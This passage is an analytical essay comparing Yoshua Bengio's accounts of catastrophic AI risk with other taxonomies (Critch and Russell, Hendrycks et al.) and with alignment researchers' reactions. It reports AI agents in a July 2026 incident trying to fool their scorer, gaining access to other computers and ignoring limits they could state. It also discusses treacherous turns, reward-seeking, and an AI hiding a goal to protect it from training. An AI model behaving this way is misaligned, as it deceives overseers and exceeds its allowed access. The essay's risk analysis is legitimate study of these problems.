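Deception plays a smaller part in Bengio's account than in Bostrom's, and this creates a difficulty for Bengio's policy. In the May essay, AI systems deceive people "initially for the benefit of people setting up the AI goals". By December he was asking governments to watch for deceptive behaviour by AI, but he still mainly recommended that developers prove their systems safe with scientific evidence. If a treacherous turn is possible, good behaviour in tests can't prove a system safe, so regulators would need other evidence, such as an understanding of what goes on inside the model.

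The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a useful test of these stories because none of the writers designed it. Nobody wanted the harm and there were many agents, so neither the murderer nor the single paperclip maximiser fits well. The agents tried to fool their scorer, as Bengio's account of reward would predict, and gained access to other computers, which resembles Christiano's influence-seeking. But they acted clumsily and within days, while Christiano imagined systems that would remain helpful for years.

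### Two classifications from June 2023

Two other attempts to organise the dangers appeared within weeks of Bengio's essay. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified large-scale harms by asking who is responsible, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. They arrived at six types:

- Many people build the systems involved, and nobody in particular is responsible.
- An AI has a much larger effect than its makers expected.
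- An AI that its makers expected to do good does harm.
- The makers know about the harm but carry on for profit or influence.
- Criminals use AI as a weapon.
- States use AI as a weapon.

Bengio's classification in the *Journal of Democracy* starts with one party who relies on another, so it needs an operator, which Critch and Russell's first type doesn't have. In one of their stories, companies hand their management to AI one after another, and the automated companies trade mostly with each other. The system becomes too fast and complicated for anyone to understand, and it slowly uses up things that people need, such as drinking water. The gradual handover that Bengio described in December is similar, but he presented it as something that organisations do and left it out of his classification.

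Bengio's account also has trouble classifying harm that a company knows about but doesn't aim for. The polluter in his May essay who pays the fine and keeps polluting isn't trying to poison anyone, but the poisoning isn't an accident. Critch and Russell treat this kind of harm as a separate type. They also separate criminals from states, which is useful because a government can refuse a licence to a criminal but is unlikely to refuse one to its own army.

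*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sorts the dangers by cause. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, also published it as a series of posts. One of these, *Catastrophic Risks from AI #5* (2023), lists the causes as malicious use, competitive pressure, accidents in complex organisations, and rogue AIs. It describes only rogue AIs as unique to AI, because many high-risk technologies involve the other three.

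Bengio and the Center for AI Safety use the word "rogue" differently. The Center uses it for an AI that pursues goals against human interests and that people may be unable to steer. It would class an AI that obeys a murderer under malicious use, whereas Bengio calls that AI rogue. Someone comparing estimates of "the risk from rogue AI" based on these two definitions could therefore see a disagreement where none exists.

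Bengio's 2023 lists most conspicuously leave out accidents in organisations. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, where an organisation's habits mattered as much as the technology. Bengio mentions negligence, but as a reason why someone might build a dangerous AI. At OpenAI in 2026, staff saw early signs of the agents' behaviour and didn't understand them, which is much closer to Chernobyl than to anything in the May essay. Some remedies for such accidents don't depend on solving alignment, since organisations can learn to report and investigate near misses.

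### Reactions from alignment researchers

Researchers who had worked on alignment for years mostly welcomed the May essay. The Center for AI Safety summarised it favourably for general readers, emphasising the difference between a toaster or calculator, which people use to reach their own goals, and an AI that works out for itself how to reach a goal. Others recommended the essay as an introduction because it avoided the field's jargon and because Bengio had become famous for building AI rather than warning about it. One reader gave much of the credit to David Krueger, an alignment researcher who, as a doctoral student, had often discussed the subject with Bengio. Bengio thanks him in the essay.

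Some people were especially pleased that Bengio asked how to stop others from building a rogue AI once somebody knows how to build a safe one. Many discussions of alignment had stopped at the first safe superintelligence, on the assumption that it would deal with any rivals. That assumption holds only if the safe system is far ahead and its owners allow it to interfere. Bengio's question remains open if several groups have systems of similar strength, or if people regard an AI that shuts down other laboratories as misaligned.

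The most common technical criticism was that Bengio had neglected inner alignment. One critic used the climate example to argue that language models already understand much of what people leave unsaid, so the harder problem is to make an AI care about it. Later events supported this criticism, since the agents of July 2026 could state the limits they then ignored.

The same critic thought wireheading was less likely than Bengio did. If training accidentally gives an AI some goal other than reward, and the AI understands its situation, it has reason to protect that goal from further training instead of pursuing reward. Such an AI would not necessarily be safer, because it would also have a reason to hide its goal. Later experiments on o3 suggest that the critic was too quick to dismiss reward-seeking, though they don't show that it is the usual result of training.

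Bengio's account also differs from earlier ones in how it describes addiction. Bengio compares pleasure to a badly written law, which makes addiction a failure of outer alignment. Alignment researchers more often treat evolution as the trainer and the whole person as the trained model, so a person who pursues pleasure at the expense of having children is an example of inner misalignment. Both descriptions can be right, because evolution shaped the brain's rewards over many generations and those rewards then train each brain during its lifetime. But they suggest different fixes. An engineer who accepts Bengio's description would try to write a better reward, which might not help if the model learns a different goal from it.

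Bengio argued that alignment must be hard because two decades of research had not solved it. A critic objected that very few people had worked on it in that time, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence of what a large field could do. Another reader answered that people have spent centuries trying to make corporations and governments serve the public, with far more effort and only partial success. This is a fair answer about institutions, but it may not apply to software, which engineers can copy, test and rewrite in ways they can't with a government.

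Others felt that the argument skipped a step, because a rogue AI would have to defeat defenders who also had AI. Many recognised the AI Scientist as a new version of the old tool AI proposal, and asked whether its safety came from its inability to act or from its lack of harmful goals. If it came only from the inability to act, that safety would disappear as soon as somebody ran a long program that the AI had written and nobody had checked carefully. Bengio and his colleagues have since based their case mainly on the lack of goals, which is a stronger argument.

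In July 2024, Bengio wrote that he had "learned a lot more about AI safety" in the year since the FAQ. His position on agents has also changed. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he suggested that an AI without agency might be the first step towards safe agents. In 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that new research had extended the design, so that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This would answer the oldest objection to tool AI, that customers want agents. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and fear that the leading companies are advancing so quickly, and spending so much, that Bengio's alternative will arrive too late to matter.
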